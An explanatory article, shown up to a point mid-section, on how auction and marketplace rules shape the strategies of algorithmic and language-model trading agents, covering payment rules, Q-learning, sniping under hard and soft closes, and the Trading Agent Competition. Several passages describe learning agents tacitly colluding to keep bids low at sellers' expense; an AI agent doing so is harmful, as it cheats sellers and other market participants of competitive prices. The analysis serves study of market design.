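# How marketplace rules shape the strategies AI trading agents learn to use

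## What are market rules, and how does a trading agent come by its strategy?

A market rule, or mechanism, turns the actions of buyers and sellers into trades and payments. Aldridge (2026) writes in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* that every market has to settle who trades, at what price and in what order. For most of history, people wrote these rules for other people, but many participants are now programs that bid, set prices or bargain on an owner's behalf. Their behavior depends partly on how their makers built them and partly on the market's rules.

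Six kinds of rule recur across auctions, online shops and exchanges:

- closing: when an auction ends, and whether a late bid extends it
- payment: who pays, and how much
- increment: the smallest step by which a bid or a price may move
- feedback: what participants learn after each round, such as the winning bid
- ranking: which sellers a platform shows to shoppers first
- timing: whether an exchange handles orders one at a time or collects them and clears them together

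People choose these rules and can change them. *Adaptive Bidding Policies for First-Price Auctions with Budget Constraints under Non-stationarity* (2026) describes a large recent case in display advertising, where software does the bidding. Sellers changed the payment rule so that the winner of an auction pays their own bid instead of the second-highest bid. Google Ad Manager, through which web publishers sell ad space, completed the switch by the end of 2019. Along with this switch, Google changed the feedback rule and began to show bidders the minimum bid that would have won after each auction.

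### Where automated agents already trade

Advertising is the clearest example of automated trade at scale. IAB's *Internet Advertising Revenue Report* (2026), which the accounting firm PwC compiles for the industry's trade body, put US revenue from "programmatic" advertising, meaning ads bought and sold by machine, at $162.4 billion for 2025, up 20.5% in a year. Non-programmatic ads, excluding search, brought in $18.0 billion. The programmatic figure includes some automated deals at a guaranteed price, so not all of that money passed through an auction.

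Automated pricing is less common, though it is spreading. The Bank of England's *This time it's personal* reports surveys from November 2025 to January 2026 in which 21% of UK firms used pricing tools that respond to market conditions. Firms' plans implied that 31% would use them a year later. The OECD's *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition in G7 Jurisdictions* (2025) lists travel, entertainment, retail and platform services among the sectors that have adopted such software.

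The EU's securities markets regulator, ESMA (2026), cited the "extended use" of AI in algorithmic trading as a reason for addressing it in guidance to national supervisors. But human traders told St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off,’ say their human counterparts*, that AI agents would not replace them soon, because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships.

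Shopping agents are at an even earlier stage. The payments company Visa sent 22 of them to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, 15 trips each. Only 57% of the trips ended in a suitable purchase or suggestion, according to Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*. AI assistants account for less than 1% of visits to retailers' websites, and 23% of adults trust generative AI to handle a transaction for them. Even so, in November 2026 OpenAI introduced a "Wallet" that lets an agent pay within limits the customer sets.

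Agents have also bargained with each other over real goods. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the AI company's employees told its language model, Claude, what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then bargained in a marketplace without their help and made 186 deals worth a little over $4,000 in total.

### What different payment rules call for

Suppose a seller offers one item to three bidders. Ann values it at 10, Ben at 8 and Cal at 5, and each hands in a single sealed bid.

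In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If all three bid their values, Ann wins, pays 8 and gains 2. She can't do better by changing her bid. If she bid 12, she would still win and pay 8, and if she bid 7, she would lose to Ben and gain nothing. Ben can't do better either, because to win he would have to outbid Ann and pay 10 for something worth 8 to him. A bidder's own bid affects whether they win but not what they pay if they do. Bidding below their value can therefore only lose them a profitable purchase, while bidding above it can only win them an unprofitable one. This makes bidding one's value a dominant strategy, meaning it is at least as good as any other strategy, whatever the other bidders do.

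An ascending auction reaches the same result in a different way. The price rises, Cal drops out at 5 and Ben at 8, and Ann wins and pays about 8. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) tested language models on a "clock" version, in which a bidder only has to decide at each price whether to stay or leave.

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Ann now gains nothing by bidding 10, the item's full value to her, so she has to bid less, which is called bid shading. How much less she should bid depends on what Ben bids, so she has no dominant strategy. The usual prediction is instead a Nash equilibrium, a set of bids where nobody can gain by changing only their own bid. If all three bidders know each other's values and bid in whole cents, one equilibrium is for Ann to bid 8.01, Ben 8.00 and Cal 5.00. Ann would risk losing the item by bidding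 less and would waste money by bidding more, while Ben could win only by paying more than 8.

Bidders seldom know that much. In the standard textbook case, each bidder knows only that the others' values are equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and a common ceiling. With three bidders, the equilibrium is for each to bid two-thirds of their value, so Ann bids 6.67, Ben 5.33 and Cal 3.33. The seller receives 6.67 here, compared with 8 under the second-price rule. Over many such auctions, however, the two rules bring in the same average revenue, so in theory a seller has little reason to prefer either. The first-price rule is harder for bidders because they must estimate the competition, which they don't need to do under the second-price rule.

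For real bidding programs, the "10" is a guess. *Learning to Bid with Unknown Private Values in Budget-Constrained First-Price Auctions* (2026) points out that an advertiser does not know before bidding what showing an ad is worth, and that the user might have bought the product without seeing it.

Many owners also do not ask their program to maximise profit. In *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions*, Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues (2026) study autobidders, programs that take a high-level goal from an advertiser and bid across many auctions to meet it. A common goal is to win as much value as possible while keeping the ratio of value to spending at or above a set minimum. Suppose the minimum is one to one, and the autobidder has just bought an item worth 10 for 5. It can now pay 10 for an item worth 8, because it will still have at least as much value (18) as spending (15). A profit-maximising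 bidder would refuse the second purchase, which loses 2. Truthful bidding in a second-price auction is a dominant strategy for the profit-maximiser but not for the autobidder, so an agent's best strategy depends on its goal as well as the payment rule.

### Written, learned or worked out from a description

A programmer can write the strategy. ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, describes static pricing systems of this kind, which automate a cost-plus formula by adding a margin to the cost. Even very crude written strategies can do well under good rules. Aldridge recounts a 1993 experiment by Gode and Sunder with "zero-intelligence" traders, programs that named random prices in a market where buyers and sellers both post offers. These programs captured nearly as much of the available gains from trade as human traders did, but only when a constraint stopped them from trading at a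 loss. Aldridge concludes that such results come mostly from the market's structure, but adds that this assumes the traders' mistakes are independent. Agents that share training data or an underlying model may all make the same mistake.

An agent can also learn by trial and error, without being told what kind of auction it is in. It adjusts its bids or prices based on how much money they bring in.

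A language model agent works out its strategy from a text that describes the market. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) argue in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* that neither formal theory nor experiments on people are a reliable guide to how these agents will behave. The agents may follow formal instructions more consistently than people do, but their choices can change with the prompt, the context and the model.

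The same rule affects each of these agents by a different route. Suppose Ann's agent has been bidding 10 against Ben's bid of 8 in second-price auctions, and the seller switches to first-price auctions overnight.

A written program that bids its owner's value keeps bidding 10, winning every time and gaining nothing, until a programmer notices. A learning agent finds that a bid of 10, which used to earn 2, now earns 0, and it gradually shifts to other bids over a number of rounds. It would have reacted the same way if the rule had stayed the same and Ben had started bidding 10, because it detects both changes only as a lower payoff. A language model agent can bid below its owner's value in the first auction, because it can read in the new description that winners pay their own bid.

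That quickness comes with sensitivity to how the market is presented. Zhu and colleagues found that four language models tended to bid below value in a sealed second-price auction and bid closer to value in an ascending clock auction, although the two formats produce the same winner and price when everyone plays well. They deliberately chose older, weaker models that still made mistakes. A better format can correct little in more capable models that already bid close to their values.

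### How Q-learning works

Most experiments on learning agents in markets use Q-learning or a relative of it. The agent keeps a table with one number, Q(a), for each action a it can take, here each bid. The number estimates how much the agent will earn from now on if it takes that action next and chooses well afterwards. After each round the agent corrects the entry for the action it has just taken:

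Q(a) ← (1 − α)Q(a) + α[r + γ max Q]

The arrow means "replace the left side with the right". The reward r is what the agent earned in the round. The discount factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how much a unit of money next round counts compared with one now. The term max Q is the largest number in the table, the agent's current estimate of what it can earn from the next round on. The learning rate α (alpha), also between 0 and 1, sets how much the new evidence changes the old estimate.

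Suppose Ann's agent is in a first-price auction against Ben, who always bids 8, and it can bid only 7 or 9. Both α and γ are 0.5, and both entries start at 4. These starting values are deliberately too high, so that trying either bid lowers its entry and leads the agent to try the other.

In round one the agent bids 7 and loses, so r = 0. The new Q(7) is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.5 × 4) = 2 + 1 = 3.

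In round two the larger entry is Q(9), still 4, so the agent bids 9. It wins, pays 9 and earns r = 1. The new Q(9) is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (1 + 0.5 × 4) = 2 + 1.5 = 3.5.

The agent now correctly prefers a bid of 9. If it keeps trying both bids, the entries settle at 2 for a bid of 9 and 1 for a bid of 7. Under second-price rules, Ann would have paid Ben's bid of 8, so r would have been 2 in round two, with no other change. The payment rule enters the formula only through r.

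Trying both bids is the difficult part. Each round corrects only one entry, so a bid that did badly early on keeps its low number until the agent tries it again. If Ben dropped to 6, a bid of 7 would earn 3, but an agent that always chose the bid with the highest entry might never find out. The usual remedy is ε-greedy exploration: with a small probability ε (epsilon) the agent picks an action at random, and otherwise it picks the one with the highest entry. *Market Design for AI Algorithms* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022) reports auction simulations in which ε is 0.001, or one random bid in a thousand on average. Banchio and Skrzypacz never let ε fall to zero because, they argue, real markets keep changing and a sensible program should keep experimenting.

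### Several learners in one market

Q-learning provably finds the right values for a single agent in an unchanging environment, provided the agent keeps trying every action and its learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace. The example above relied on the environment staying the same, since Ben's bid never changed.

The proof no longer applies if Ben is also replaced by a learning agent. The payoff to Ann from a bid of 9 then depends on what Ben's agent bids, and that agent is revising its own table in response to hers. Each entry in Ann's table therefore averages over results against strategies that Ben's agent has since changed. Banchio and Skrzypacz note that if two such agents did settle on constant bids, each bid would have to be a best response to the other, making the pair a Nash equilibrium. But the agents are not guaranteed to settle, and in some auctions their bids cycle.

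Anagnostides and colleagues proved the stronger result that autobidders' bids in second-price auctions can be chaotic in the mathematical sense, meaning that a tiny difference at the start grows exponentially and makes long-run prediction practically impossible. When bidding proceeds in rounds, this can happen with only two autobidders and two items, although the learning rate must be fairly large. The proof shows that such markets exist but not how common they are, and the continuous-time version relies on a carefully constructed set of items and reserve prices.

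### Tacit collusion

Learning agents can also profit from tacit collusion, in which they keep prices above, or bids below, the competitive benchmark without any agreement or communication. That benchmark is the one-shot Nash equilibrium, where each participant chooses its best response to the others in a single round.

Bidders can sustain low bids when they meet in repeated auctions. Suppose two bidders both value an item at 10, bid in whole numbers under first-price rules and split ties by coin toss. In a single auction, it is an equilibrium for both to bid 9, which gives each an expected gain of 0.5. If both bid 2, each has an expected gain of 4, but this is not an equilibrium in a single auction because either bidder could bid 3 and gain 7 for certain.

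Suppose the auction repeats forever with γ = 0.9, and each bidder follows a simple policy: bid 2 as long as the other does, and switch permanently to 9 if the other deviates. Continuing to bid 2 earns a bidder a discounted total of 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40. Deviating earns 7 immediately and 0.5 in each later round, for a discounted total of 11.5. Both bidders therefore keep bidding low, even though they never exchange messages. With these payoffs, the low bids hold for any γ above about 0.46. Bidders who value the future less than that earn more by deviating.

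This policy works only if the agent has a memory and some sign that the other side has deviated. Learning agents can sometimes earn collusive profits without either. Aldridge reports that Dou and colleagues found two ways simulated traders reach such profits. One is through threats of punishment, as above, and the other is through shared biases in how the agents learn, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". Rules that hide the information agents need to punish each other would not correct a shared bias.

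### Benign for whom?

From here on, a benign strategy means one that leaves prices and allocations near the competitive benchmark and does not rely on deception, coordination against others or wasteful racing. This standard judges the effect on the whole market, so it can conflict with what an agent's owner wants. In the example, the agents serve the two bidders at 2 very well, but the seller loses 7 of the 9 it would have received. In a shop, the sellers instead benefit from high prices at the buyers' expense.

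The platform that writes the rules has interests too. If it takes a percentage of each sale, it gains from higher prices unless they drive away too many buyers. Its choice of feedback rule can also affect its revenue. Banchio and Skrzypacz cite simulations of online advertising by Decarolis and colleagues in which giving the bidding algorithms more detailed information tended to raise the advertisers' rewards and lower the auctioneer's revenue.

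The benchmark also doesn't guarantee that owners share the gains evenly. In parallel runs of Project Deal, Anthropic assigned some employees a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, and others a weaker one, Claude Haiku 4.5, under the same rules. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less, when the median price was $12. A broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did, although the human buyer and seller were the same. Employees rated the deals as equally fair whichever model had represented them, and of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them.

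## How does the rule for ending an auction change when agents bid?

Around 2000, eBay and Amazon ran online auctions under nearly identical rules, except for how the auctions ended. eBay used a hard close, where each auction stopped at a time announced in advance, most often after seven days. Amazon used a soft close, where any bid in the last ten minutes extended the auction until ten minutes had passed without a bid.

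On both sites, people bid by proxy. A bidder enters a maximum, and the site bids for them, going only as high as it must to keep them in the lead. Suppose Ann enters a maximum of 10, Ben enters 8, and the smallest allowed raise is 0.25. The site raises Ann's bid to 8.25, and she wins at that price. Apart from the extra 0.25, she pays what she would have paid in a sealed second-price auction, where bidding one's value is a dominant strategy. So eBay advised people to enter their true maximum once, early, and let the site bid for them.

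Many of them sniped instead. They held back until the last minute or the last few seconds, so that rivals could not answer.

### Late bids on the two sites

Roth and Ockenfels (2002), in *Last-Minute Bidding and the Rules for Ending Second-Price Auctions*, compared 240 eBay auctions with 240 Amazon auctions that ended between October 1999 and January 2000. Each set contained 120 auctions of computers and 120 of antiques, and the two sets had 2,279 bidders in total. On eBay, 20% of bidders placed their last bid in the final hour, compared with 7% on Amazon. Bids arrived in the final minute of 89 eBay auctions and one Amazon auction, and in the final ten seconds of 29 eBay auctions and no Amazon auctions. Because a late bid extends an Amazon auction, Roth and Ockenfels timed each Amazon bid against the deadline in force when it came in.

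Some reasons for bidding late aren't strategic. People procrastinate, or they want to stay free to bid on a similar item elsewhere, and search pages may list the auctions that end soonest first. These reasons should apply about equally on both sites, so they can't account for the gap.

Roth and Ockenfels found that more experienced bidders bid later on eBay and earlier on Amazon, although the Amazon effect was only weakly significant. They measured experience roughly, by the number of ratings a bidder had received from trading partners. We would expect this pattern if people gradually learn what works under each rule.

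Buyers and sellers chose which site to use, so the comparison isn't a controlled experiment. eBay was also much bigger, with about ten times as many computer listings. Differences between the sites' users could explain some of the gap in timing, but it is harder to see how they would cause experience to have opposite effects on bidders on the two sites.

Roth and Ockenfels also sent questionnaires to 368 people who had bid in the last minute on eBay, and a fifth of them replied. Of these, 91% said they usually planned from early on to bid late, mostly to avoid a bidding war or keep the price down. More than 90% never used sniping software, so this is evidence about people bidding by hand. Bidding late was risky, since 86% had at least once started a bid that failed to arrive before the close, and about 90% had sometimes been unable to get to the computer when they planned to bid. The median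 estimate was that each problem spoiled one planned bid in ten.

### Why bid late if the bid may not arrive?

Ockenfels and Roth (2006), in *Late and multiple bidding in second price Internet auctions*, built a model in which the risk that a last-moment bid won't arrive is part of the reason to wait. Until the final instant, every bid arrives and rivals have time to answer it. At the final instant, each bidder can send one more bid, which nobody can answer but which arrives only with probability p.

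Suppose Ann and Ben both value an item at 10, the minimum bid is 1 and p is 0.8. (The example leaves out the small step between bids, which makes little difference here.) If both enter 10 early, the price goes straight to 10 and neither gains anything.

Now suppose both bidders instead follow the same plan. Each waits until the final instant to bid 10, but bids 10 immediately if the other bids early. If both keep to the plan, there are four possible outcomes.

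| Bids that arrive | Probability | Price | Ann's gain | Ben's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both | 0.64 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| only Ann's | 0.16 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| only Ben's | 0.16 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| neither | 0.04 | no sale | 0 | 0 |

Each bidder's expected gain is 0.16 × 9 = 1.44, which matches the paper's general formula, p(1 − p)(H − m), where H is the common value and m is the minimum bid. Ann can't increase her expected gain by changing her strategy. If she bids early, Ben responds by bidding 10 and her gain falls to zero. If she bids at the final instant, she can do no better than bid her value. The same is true for Ben, so mutual sniping is a Nash equilibrium.

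When both bidders bid late, the seller's expected revenue is 0.64 × 10 + 0.32 × 1 = 6.72, compared with 10 when both bid early. The bidders gain 2.88 of the 3.28 difference. Nobody receives the other 0.40, because the item goes unsold in 4% of auctions.

Roth and Ockenfels describe this as a kind of implicit collusion against the seller. As in the earlier example of two bidders who both bid 2, the threat of higher bids sustains it. But these bidders don't have to meet again, because each can carry out the threat within the same auction. Early bidding and mutual sniping are both equilibria of that one auction, so the competitive benchmark doesn't determine which price to expect.

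The two values don't have to be equal. Ariely, Ockenfels and Roth (2005), in *An experimental analysis of ending rules in Internet auctions*, work through a case in which one bidder values the item at 10 and the other at 6, again with a minimum bid of 1 and p at 0.8. If both bid early, the first bidder wins at 6 and gains 4. If both snipe, that bidder gains 9 with probability 0.16 and 4 with probability 0.64, so the expected gain is still 4. The second bidder's expected gain rises from 0 to 0.80. However, when both snipe, the item goes to the bidder who values it less in 16% of auctions.

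The plan stops working under a soft close. Suppose only Ann's last-instant bid arrives. She would win at 1 on eBay, but on Amazon her bid extends the auction, Ben sees it and bids 10, and her gain disappears. Sniping on Amazon still exposes her to the risk of a lost bid, without the advantage it has on eBay.

Ockenfels and Roth reason backwards to rule out the possibility that the two bidders wait for the end of the extension instead. Each bid has to raise the price by at least one step and neither bidder will go above 10, so there is a last possible extension. In that extension both would bid 10 while their bids were still certain to arrive, and neither would gain. Neither therefore has a reason to risk a late bid in the extension before it, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the start of the auction. The proof assumes that the bidders value the item equally and that a bidder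 who gains nothing either way would rather win than lose. Ockenfels and Roth warn that late bidding might still make sense under a soft close in other circumstances.

### Two other reasons to wait

Sniping can also be profitable without collusion if the rival bids naively. Suppose Ann values an item at 10 and Ben values it at 8, but Ben treats the proxy system like an ordinary auction, bidding the minimum of 1 and raising his bid only when someone outbids him. If Ann bids early, Ben keeps raising his bid until the price reaches 8, and she gains 2. If she waits until the last instant under a hard close, Ben's bid is still about 1 when hers arrives. With p at 0.8, she expects to gain 0.8 × 9 = 7.2. Under a soft close, Ben would have time to respond, so her expected gain from bidding late would be only 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, less than the 2 she gets by bidding early.

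The closing rule would affect a Q-learning agent choosing between early and late bids against Ben only through these rewards. With enough trials, its table would give higher values to late bids under the hard close and to early bids under the soft close, even though the agent would have no representation of how the auction ends.

Experts also bid late to hide what they know. In Ockenfels and Roth's model, a dealer can tell a genuine antique from a fake and a collector can't, but the collector would pay more for a genuine one. If the dealer bids early, the collector infers that the piece is genuine and outbids him, so the dealer waits. The collector could make a low bid without knowing whether the piece is genuine, but would then win a genuine piece only if the dealer's late bid failed to arrive. Suppose a genuine piece is worth 10 to the collector, the minimum bid is 1, and p, the probability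 that a late bid arrives, is 0.8. A blind bid then earns 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 on average when the piece is genuine and loses 1 when it is fake, so the collector does better to stay out if there are more than 1.8 fakes for every genuine piece. Under a soft close, the dealer's bid reveals that the piece is genuine while the collector still has time to respond, and in the model the dealer never wins.

One survey respondent with a long trading record put the problem this way: "I know that certain other parties will always chase my bid."

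All three accounts predict more sniping on eBay than on Amazon, so that difference doesn't favor any one of them. If experts are hiding information, late bids should be more common for goods that take expertise to judge. Roth and Ockenfels found this on eBay, where bids arrived in the last five minutes in 59% of antiques auctions and 40% of computer auctions. On Amazon the figure was about 3% for both. The other two accounts make different predictions about what happens when late bids become more reliable. Collusive sniping depends on some bids getting lost, so its gain, p(1 − p)(H − m), falls to zero when p reaches 1, whereas sniping against naive bidders becomes more profitable as p rises.

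### The closing rule in the laboratory

Ariely and colleagues tested this with paid human participants, randomly assigned to different kinds of auction with two bidders in each. A computer drew each person's value for the item between $6 and $10 and told only that person, so nobody had any expertise to hide. The minimum bid was $1 and the bid increment was 25 cents.

Each auction began with an early stage that continued until a round passed without a bid, so bidders always had time to respond. In the late stage that followed, each person could make one more bid. If a late bid arrived in the soft-close version, the early stage reopened. The two hard-close versions ended after the late stage. A late bid had an 80% chance of arriving in one of them and always arrived in the other. A fourth group took part in sealed-bid auctions, which had only the late stage.

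In all three versions with an early stage, about 40% of bidders bid late at first. By the eighteenth auction, the share of bidders who bid late differed widely between the versions.

| Closing rule | Chance that a late bid arrives | Bidders who bid late in auction 18 | Early-stage price as a share of the final price, after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft close | 80% | about 10% | over 90% |
| Hard close, risky | 80% | about 50% | about 70% |
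| Hard close, safe | 100% | about 80% | under 50% |

Random assignment rules out differences in clientele, so the closing rule alone can produce the pattern seen on eBay and Amazon. People also sniped more when late bids were sure to go through. That counts against collusion as the main motive and fits the idea that they were responding to rivals who raised their bids bit by bit. Such rivals were common in the early stage, and under both hard closes, people who made more early bids tended to earn less.

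The last column of the table shows price discovery, meaning how well the current price indicates the final price. Under the safe hard close, the price in the early stage was less than half the final price.

The effects on revenue and efficiency were smaller. The soft close brought in slightly more money than the other formats, and the item went slightly more often to the person who valued it most, but these differences were significant only at the 6% level in one-sided tests. Among practised bidders, the person with the higher value won 98% of auctions under the safe hard close and 88% under the risky one, and median revenue was $6.73 and $6.62 respectively. Most of the damage from sniping therefore seems to come from bids failing to arrive rather than arriving late. That damage depends on the 20% failure rate that the experimenters chose, and it would probably be smaller with more than two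 bidders.

A soft close may not be the best choice for every seller. Roth and Ockenfels point out that experts who can spot valuable objects will prefer auctions with a hard close, because it protects their information. An antiques seller might lose some revenue to sniping but recover part of it from the experts a hard close attracts.

### Bidding around the extension

Yahoo, a third site, let sellers choose between a hard close and a five-minute extension. In preliminary work that Roth and Ockenfels cite, this choice had a less clear effect on late bidding.

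A bidder could also try to get around a soft close by bidding just before the window in which a bid triggers an extension. If the window is ten minutes, the bidder would bid with slightly more than ten minutes left. Rivals would still have the whole window to respond, so the tactic can surprise only those who have stopped watching. It should rarely work against a program that checks the price every few seconds, so a soft close may work better among programs than among people.

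### Programs that snipe

The first bidding agents to spread on eBay were simple hand-written programs. A customer of the sniping service eSnipe chose an amount, and the program submitted it a few seconds before the auction ended. By eSnipe's own figures, 4.5% of its bids failed to arrive in September 2000, while people who sniped by hand estimated their combined risk of failure at about 20%.

More reliable bidding software weakens the motive to collude through mutual sniping and strengthens the motive to exploit people who raise their bids by hand. In the example where both bidders value the item at 10, raising p from 0.8 to 0.955 cuts each bidder's gain from mutual sniping from 1.44 to about 0.39, while Ann's gain from sniping against the naive Ben rises from 7.2 to about 8.6.

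If every bidder had a perfectly reliable sniping program, all the bids would arrive together in the last instant, and the auction would work like a sealed second-price auction. Each program's owner would do best to enter roughly what the item was worth to them, and the seller would receive about the second-highest value. The early price would be uninformative, but this kind of sniping would do little harm.

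### The Trading Agent Competition

More elaborate programs played in the Trading Agent Competition, which researchers first held in the summer of 2000. In each 15-minute game, eight programs competed for flights, hotel rooms and entertainment tickets, each acting as a travel agent for eight imaginary clients. A separate ascending auction sold 16 rooms for each hotel and night. The 16 highest bids each won a room, at the price of the 16th-highest bid.

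The organisers expected programs to wait until the end before bidding on hotels, so they added a rule that a hotel auction could close early after roughly a minute without new bids. *ATTac-2000* (Stone, Littman and colleagues, 2011) describes how the winning program got around this. For most of the game, it offered a dollar more than the current price for a few cheap rooms. These bids helped to keep the auction open, and if it closed early anyway, the program got some rooms at low prices. The program's designers were prepared to waste up to $40 or $50 per type of room on this.

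Meanwhile the program timed how long it needed to calculate and submit a set of bids. This took from 10 seconds to well over a minute, depending on server load. When only twice that time remained, the program bought its flights and placed its real hotel bids, often above $1,000 a room.

The agent waited in order to stay flexible, not to catch rivals off guard. Flight prices were as likely to fall as to rise, so waiting cost nothing on average. Hotel prices could only go up, so later prices were a better guide to the final ones. Since a client with a flight and no room was worth nothing, it made sense to put off choosing a trip for as long as possible. Roth and Ockenfels had listed this wish for flexibility among the non-strategic reasons for late bidding. A programmer can have that motive under almost any closing rule that permits waiting.

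In 2000 the hotel auctions usually all closed at the end of the game, so the rule against inactivity had achieved little. For 2001 the organisers switched to closing one randomly chosen hotel auction each minute from the fourth minute on, as *Price Prediction in a Trading Agent Competition* (2011) describes.

Unlike an extension, a random close may still let a late bidder avoid a counterbid, but bidders don't know in advance when the auction will close. When eight hotel auctions closed one at a time in random order, a program that waited until just before the eighth minute had an even chance of finding the auction it needed already closed. If it waited until just before the last closing time, the chance was seven in eight.

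*Decision-Theoretic Bidding Based on Learned Density Models in Simultaneous, Interacting Auctions* (Stone, Schapire and colleagues, 2011) describes the same research group's next program, ATTac-2001, which behaved quite differently. It treated every open hotel auction as if it would be the next to close. It predicted the other prices from records of past games, worked out how much a room would add to its expected profit, and bid that amount, revising its bids as the game went on. Another program, livingagents, chose its trips at the start, bid $1,001 for every room those trips required and never revised its plan. These two programs finished at the top of the 2001 competition.

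Bidding early and high is safe only while other bidders keep prices down. Stone and colleagues built an imitation of livingagents and played it against their own program, ATTac-2001. When one imitator faced seven copies of ATTac-2001, it averaged 2,869 points and the copies averaged between about 2,500 and 2,600. When seven imitators faced one ATTac-2001, it scored 2,431 and they averaged minus 4,880, because they had all promised to pay almost anything for the same rooms.

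The random close stopped programs from waiting for the final minute, but the early bidding that replaced it was not always sensible. Another change in 2001 was that flight prices tended to rise during the game, which gave programs a separate reason to commit early. Some waiting probably survived within each minute, because the server updated hotel prices only on the minute, so a bid in the last second revealed no more than one at the start.

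### Language model bidders on an imitation eBay

The timing of all these programs' bids came from strategies written by people who had studied the rules, whereas language model agents get only a description of the rules. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o bid in an auction modelled on eBay, as an addition to a larger comparison of auction formats.

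Three copies of GPT-4o competed in each auction, with values drawn between $0 and $99. The auction ran for ten periods, which the prompt called days, and on each day a bidder could raise its maximum or hold. The bidders moved one after another in random order, except on the tenth day, when all three decided at once without seeing each other's choices. Half of the auctions ended after that day. In the other half, the prompt contained an extra paragraph saying that a new maximum bid on the last day would extend the auction by another day.

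Shah and colleagues recorded when the eventual winner last raised its maximum bid. Under the hard close, this happened in the last scheduled period in 19 of 30 auctions. Under the soft close, it happened in the last scheduled period in 2 of 30 auctions and during an extension in one more. The median was the tenth period under the hard close and between the fifth and sixth under the soft close.

Thirty auctions per rule is a small sample, but the difference is too large to put down to luck. The 95% confidence intervals are about 46% to 78% for the hard close and about 2% to 21% for the soft close. The exact percentages matter less, and Shah and colleagues rely only on which rule produced more late bids. Their measure also can't distinguish a sniper, which makes no bids for nine days and then wins on the tenth, from a bidder that raised its bid every day and happened to win on the tenth.

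In the laboratory, people at first bid late equally often under every rule, but with practice their bidding came to differ between rules. GPT-4o started each auction without feedback from earlier ones, yet the extra paragraph in its prompt was enough to make its bidding differ too.

GPT-4o might have produced this difference by working out that rivals can answer a late bid under one rule but not the other. Or it might have repeated what people have written about online auctions, since sniping on eBay and its rarity on Amazon were well-known findings long before the model was trained. The prompts told the bidders that they were on eBay under both rules, so the name alone can't explain the difference. But a model that had absorbed the link between extensions and less sniping would also respond to the extra paragraph, without reasoning about it.

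The prompt mentioned no risk that a late bid would get lost, which corresponds to p = 1, where the collusive motive for bidding late vanishes. The bidders also knew their own values, so they had no expertise to conceal. The remaining reason to snipe is to counter rivals who raise their bids step by step. If the rivals had entered their full values on the first day, a bidder would have gained nothing by waiting. Whether the late bids were good strategy therefore depends on how the other two copies were bidding, which can't be inferred from the timing of the winning bid.

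A cleaner test would remove the name eBay, describe the sale in unfamiliar terms and vary the chance that a late bid arrives. A bidder should respond to that chance if it reasons from the rule, but would have little reason to if it is repeating a familiar association. The test would also need newer models than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024. In the same paper, the later reasoning model GPT-5-mini bid almost exactly as theory predicts in sealed auctions where GPT-4o made sizeable errors, but Shah and colleagues did not run it on the imitation eBay. A stronger model would have no reason to snipe against rivals that enter their full value at the start, so better reasoning could reduce late bidding under a hard close as easily as increase it.

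## Why do learning bidders bid low in first-price auctions and not in second-price ones?

eBay would work like a sealed second-price auction if bidders could reliably snipe, or bid in the last seconds, while display advertising has switched to first-price auctions. In theory, sellers should earn about the same under either rule, but their revenue can differ widely when the bidders are learning agents.

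Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, put two Q-learning agents into a long series of auctions. Each agent valued the item at 1 in every round and chose among 19 bids, from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. A coin toss settled ties. After each auction, an agent saw only its own payoff, and its only record of past rounds was its table of estimates. The learning rate α was 0.05 and the discount factor γ was 0.99. About 2.5% of bids were random at first, and this share shrank towards zero.

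In 1,000 simulations of a million auctions each, both agents ended up bidding 0.95 every time under second-price rules, so the seller received 0.95. Under first-price rules, they also ended up matching each other's bids, but those bids varied widely from run to run, and the seller received 0.24 on average.

One-shot theory doesn't predict this gap. With these 19 bids, the only equilibrium of a single second-price auction is for both bidders to bid 0.95. A first-price auction has two equilibria, one with both at 0.95 and one with both at 0.90, so revenue should differ by at most 0.05. Threats of punishment don't explain the gap either, because agents without a memory can't carry them out. By Banchio and Skrzypacz's formulas, bidders who could carry them out would sustain bids of 0.05 by threatening to bid 0.95 forever, but they would need nearly the same patience under both rules, with γ above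 0.49 in first-price auctions and above 0.51 in second-price ones.

To test whether the agents had stopped experimenting before they found something better, Banchio and Skrzypacz ran 100 million auctions in which one bid in a thousand stayed random throughout. The agents still spent most of their time at 0.95 under second-price rules and at much lower bids under first-price rules, though in the first-price auctions they now moved among several low bids.

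### Which deviations pay when both bid 0.2

Suppose Ann's agent and Ben's agent both value the item at 1 and both bid 0.2. Each wins half the time and gains 0.8 when it does, so each earns 0.4 a round on average. The table shows what Ann's agent would earn by changing its bid while Ben's stays at 0.2.

| Ann's bid | Her gain, first-price | Her gain, second-price |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (a tie) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
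| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

Under second-price rules, all 15 higher bids double her gain. Under first-price rules, only seven of them raise her gain above 0.4, and the best is one step above Ben's. Banchio and Skrzypacz drew four possible explanations from differences like these and tested each with a further simulation.

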